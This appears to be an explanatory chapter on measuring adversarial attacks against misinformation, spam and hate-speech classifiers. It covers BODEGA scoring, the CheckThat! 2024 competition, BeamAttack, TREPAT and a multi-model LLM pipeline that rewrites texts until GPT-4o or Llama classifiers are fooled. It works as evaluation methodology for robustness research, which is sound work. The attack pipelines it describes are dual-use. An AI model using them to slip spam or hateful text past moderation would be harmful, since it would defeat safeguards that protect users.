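BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers, uses a product. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, the paper that introduced it, argues that there is no easy way to choose a similarity cut-off that guarantees an unchanged label. BODEGA therefore requires only a label flip and treats similarity as a grade:

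$$\text{BODEGA}(x,x') = \text{Con}(x,x') \times \text{Sem}(x,x') \times \text{Char}(x,x').$$

- **Con**, the confusion score, is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Sem**, the semantic score, comes from BLEURT, a model trained to score how closely a sentence matches a reference sentence. The program splits longer texts into sentences, pairs each sentence with its closest counterpart by edit distance, and averages the BLEURT scores. It clips any score outside the range from 0 to 1.
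- **Char** is the character score based on edit distance.

An attack's overall score is the average over all attacked texts, and each failed attack counts as 0.

In BODEGA's fact-checking task, the classifier reads a passage from Wikipedia and decides whether it supports or refutes a claim. One passage describes *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film. An attack changed the claim that it is "an American 1986 film" to say 1987. The edit changes one of about 265 characters in the passage and claim, so the character score is 1 − 1/265, or 0.996. For this task, the program scores the passage and the claim separately and averages the two. Suppose BLEURT gives 1 to the unchanged passage and 0.90 to the altered claim. The semantic score is then 0.95, and the total is

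$$1 \times 0.95 \times 0.996 = 0.946.$$

The total is close to the maximum, but the claim is now false, so a classifier that changes its answer from "supported" to "refuted" is correct. The BLEURT values here are invented, but the edit is real and was among the 20 highest-scoring in its task.

BODEGA examined 80 such edits, the top 20 from each of four tasks, and judged that 82.5% had kept the original meaning. This count is generous because it includes edits that changed the meaning of a less important sentence, such as one that moved a news report from "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo". Only 29% of the edited texts meant exactly the same as the originals. There were no failures in propaganda detection, one in partisan news, five in fact checking and eight in rumour detection. Since these were the best-scoring edits, the rest probably preserved meaning less often.

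The character score biases the total against paraphrase. Changing "no help" to "no assistance", which is harmless, had a character score of 0.58, while changing "now late" to "not late", which reverses the meaning, had 0.95. If both edits flip the label, the reversal gets the higher total unless its semantic score is below about 0.61.

Multiplying the checks' scores together works for qualities that come in degrees, such as closeness of wording, but it works badly for links, names and numbers, because a nearly correct phone number is useless. A researcher could require links, names and numbers to stay the same and use graded scores for the rest.

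### The CheckThat! 2024 shared task

Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe a competition in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers and BODEGA scores decided the ranking. The five datasets covered partisan news, propaganda, fact checking, rumours on Twitter and COVID-19 misinformation, with 400 to 595 texts to attack in each. There were three classifiers for each dataset:

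- BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network;
- BERT;
- a RoBERTa model trained on adversarial examples from the BERT-ATTACK program, which the organisers revealed a week before the deadline.

The automatic ranking averaged BODEGA scores over all 15 combinations of dataset and classifier. For the human ranking, the organisers drew 100 successful edits per team from the attacks on RoBERTa in fact checking. They chose this task because even a small edit can change a claim. One participant and one organiser compared each edit with its original, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether it preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

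The last column below estimates how often each attack flipped the label while keeping the meaning. It is the share of labels flipped multiplied by the share of judged edits that kept the meaning.

| Team | Main edits | BODEGA, all 15 | BODEGA, judged setting | Labels flipped (%) | Meaning kept (%) | Flipped and kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Replaced words | 0.75 | 0.80 | 100 | 11 | 11 |
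| TextTrojaners | Replaced or deleted words | 0.71 | 0.82 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.48 | 0.66 | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replaced words | 0.38 | 0.51 | 68 | 96 | 65 |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 0.44 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

*(The "labels flipped" column and the two after it refer to the judged setting.)*

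The top two teams in the automatic ranking came fifth and sixth in the human ranking, and the team that came last in the automatic ranking came first in the human one. MMU_NLP has the best estimate in the last column, although it came first in neither ranking. Failed attacks did not count in the human ranking, so SINAI was not penalised for flipping only half the labels.

Besides the problem with multiplication, the semantic scores on their own don't match the judges' assessments. They average 0.84 for TextTrojaners and 0.78 for MMU_NLP.

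*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* describes the winning entry, which tried several attacks in turn until one flipped the label. One attack could replace up to seven words, including digits. Przybyła and colleagues found that OpenFact's edits changed key details such as times and places, so a rule protecting names and numbers would have blocked many of those edits.

The human ranking is limited because the judges assessed only meaning, so they had no reason to reject look-alike letters, which a spelling check would usually block. Fact checking is also the hardest of the five tasks for word replacement. One changed word matters less in a news article of several hundred words, so the figures of 7% and 11% may not apply to the other datasets.

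In the competition, too, a high score on one measure could make up for a low score on another. On COVID-19 tweets classified by BERT, SINAI scored 0.41 in total and BERT-ATTACK, which the organisers ran for comparison, scored 0.42. The totals were close even though SINAI flipped 47% of the labels with a semantic score of 0.89 and BERT-ATTACK flipped 74% with a semantic score of 0.60.

### BeamAttack's two sets of results

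The TextTrojaners team described its attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025). The attack did very well on the automatic measures, flipping every fact-checking label for all three classifiers, with BODEGA scores from 0.76 to 0.82. But the human judges found that 7% of its edits preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical.

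All the judged samples came from the fact-checking dataset. The team says 96% of them were attacks on RoBERTa, while the organisers say all of them were. The 7% result therefore covers one dataset and essentially one classifier.

Like BAE, BeamAttack takes its replacements from a language model that predicts a hidden word, so they can be antonyms or unrelated words. In one example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". BeamAttack can also delete words, which the team suspects caused many of the nonsensical results.

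The search gives these bad suggestions many chances to succeed. At each step, the program keeps the most promising partial edits and tries replacements in each. For fact checking with RoBERTa, it was set to keep 60 partial edits and try 80 replacements in each, for up to 4,800 candidates per step. The program ranks candidates only by how far they move the classifier towards a wrong label. Once it has ten versions that flip the label, it returns the one with the highest BLEURT score.

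BODEGA also uses BLEURT to compute its semantic score, so the program chooses its final text with part of the measure that will grade it. If BLEURT overrates one of the ten versions, the program is more likely to return that one. A grade from a different model would be better evidence, though that model might share some of BLEURT's errors.

The program also reused words that worked. Across 6,503 successful edits on all five datasets, "facts" appeared as a replacement in 559 and "advertisement" in 488. Such words may expose a weakness in the classifiers, but they can hardly have preserved the meaning of so many different texts.

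### Why a search collects errors

Even an accurate check lets bad edits through if a program tries enough of them. To see what this does to a success rate, suppose that:

- 10% of the edits a program tries are good;
- the filter accepts 80% of good edits and 5% of bad ones;
- a good edit flips the label 2% of the time, and a bad edit 40% of the time.

The chance that an edit is good, passes the filter and flips the label is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.02, or 0.0016. The chance that an edit is bad, passes and flips the label is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.018. Bad edits therefore make up 92% of the successes, although the filter stops 95% of bad edits.

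If the edits are independent and the program returns the first success it finds, the success rate after $N$ edits is $1 - (1-0.0196)^N$.

| Edits tried per text | Reported success (%) | Valid success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 63 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 98 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 100 | 8.2 |

With 500 tries, the attack appears to defeat the classifier every time, but only about one returned text in twelve is valid. BeamAttack averaged 499 queries per text in the judged setting. The invented error rates show how a nearly perfect success rate can occur alongside a very low share of valid texts, but they don't explain BeamAttack's 7%.

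Now suppose the company makes its classifier ten times as resistant to good edits, so that they flip the label 0.2% of the time instead of 2%. After 200 tries, the reported success rate falls only from 98.1% to 97.4%.

A real search favours edits that lower the classifier's confidence in the original label, rather than picking edits at random. With a good classifier, a reliable way to lower that confidence is to change the text so that the original label no longer applies. The share of bad edits may therefore be higher than in this example. A better source of replacements raises the share of good edits before any check runs.

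### Rewriting with language models

A language model that sees the whole sentence should be a better source of edits than one that guesses a hidden word. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, tested this with an attack called TREPAT. It works in four steps:

1. Split the text into short fragments.
2. Have a language model rewrite each fragment, for example in a less formal style.
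3. Break each rewrite into separate changes, such as "rise of" → "surge in".
4. Apply the changes in different combinations until the label flips.

TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words, and changes that affect more than two thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the whole text. It can query the classifier at most 50 times per text. It has no minimum similarity score, so preserving the original meaning depends largely on the instructions to the language model.

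The query limit made word-by-word attacks less effective on long texts. When BERT classified partisan news, BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack flipped no labels within 50 queries, while TREPAT flipped 18.5%. On the fact-checking task, TREPAT flipped 44%, BERT-ATTACK 31% and BeamAttack 10%.

Two linguists then compared edits from TREPAT and the best rival attack without knowing which was which. The sample contained 350 comparisons, all on texts where both attacks had succeeded. The table shows how often the linguists preferred TREPAT.

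| Task | Better at keeping the meaning (%) | More natural language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 63.6 | 52.5 |
| Fact checking | 65.8 | 40.5 |
| Rumours | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| Partisan news | 75.0 | 59.4 |

The linguists preferred TREPAT on meaning in every task, but they were only comparing two edits. An edit that blurs a detail would beat one that changes a name, even if neither is valid. The percentages also leave out cases where the linguists answered "both" or "neither". The rival was BERT-ATTACK or a faster version of it in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier, so the comparison was fairly easy to win. When both linguists picked a winner for the same pair, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness, compared with 50% for guessing.

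Applying only some of a model's changes can also break the grammar. One of TREPAT's edits contained "their sincerely-held belief beliefs".

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models for almost every part of an attack, including the check on meaning. They attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024, which they used to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In the main version, one model explained why the classifier assigned its label, a second turned the explanation into instructions, a third rewrote the text, and a fourth scored its similarity to the original. The score had to reach 7 when GPT-4o did the scoring and 6 when Llama did. After a failure, the program gave the models the reason and tried again, for up to eight rounds of feedback.

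With GPT-4o in every role, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of hate-speech texts, 75.0% of toxic comments, 65.5% of fake-news statements, and 51.5% and 47.4% of messages in two spam collections. The texts were so fluent that a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of normal texts missed at least 91% of them in every test. Protection against such rewrites therefore depends almost entirely on the check of meaning, because fluency checks add little.

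That check made serious mistakes. When Sultana and colleagues inspected the results, they found that:

- a simpler version of the attack had often cut spam messages down to fragments, which Llama still scored as very similar;
- the models often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses in spam with placeholders;
- hateful and toxic texts had become less aggressive;
- some fake-news statements contained invented scenarios but still had high similarity scores.

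Sultana and colleagues point out that an attacker could put the real links and numbers back by hand, but the classifier might then recognise the message as spam again, so the program would have to query the classifier with the finished message. The softened hate speech raises a more basic doubt about the 96.8%, which includes an unknown number of texts that are no longer hateful and that the classifier was right to let through.

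The feedback also gives the search several chances to pass the similarity check. In the main experiments, the same language model was attacker, classifier and judge, so the same weaknesses could affect all three roles. Sultana and colleagues also ran the attack with GPT-4o against Llama as the classifier, and it succeeded on 93.1% of hate-speech texts and 47.8% to 60.9% of texts in the other collections. Using a separate classifier therefore didn't stop the attack, but GPT-4o was still judging its own rewrites.

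### What a paper has to report

A success rate is hard to interpret without the details below.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which texts count in the total | Texts that the classifier already gets wrong can raise or lower the rate |
| Every constraint, with its model, version, scale, cut-off and reference text | The same number can describe a strict limit or a loose one |
| When each constraint applies | A score on the finished text doesn't block anything during the search |
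| Edits and queries allowed per text, and any second attack after a failure | More attempts find more of the checks' errors |
| Each part of a combined score | Very different attacks can have the same total |
| Whether the search used the grading measure | Selecting texts by a score inflates that score |
| Human judgements of a random sample of successes | Automatic checks can approve mostly bad edits |
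| Human judgements of rejected edits that flipped the label | Strict checks can hide real classifier errors |

Reports of the human study should also give the exact question, the number of judges, how well they agreed, and their ratings of unedited texts. Judges should assess the gold label and the meaning separately, and a program or a person should test whether links and contact details still work. The sample must come from the same datasets and classifiers used to measure the success rate.

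A usable result for the rail company might read as follows. The classifier had labelled 400 complaints correctly. For 240 of them, the attack found an edit that passed every check and flipped the label, a success rate of 60%. Readers examined a random 100 of the 240 and found 45 valid. The estimated rate of valid success is therefore 0.60 × 0.45, or 27%. The 95% confidence interval, based on the size of the human sample, is about 21% to 33%.
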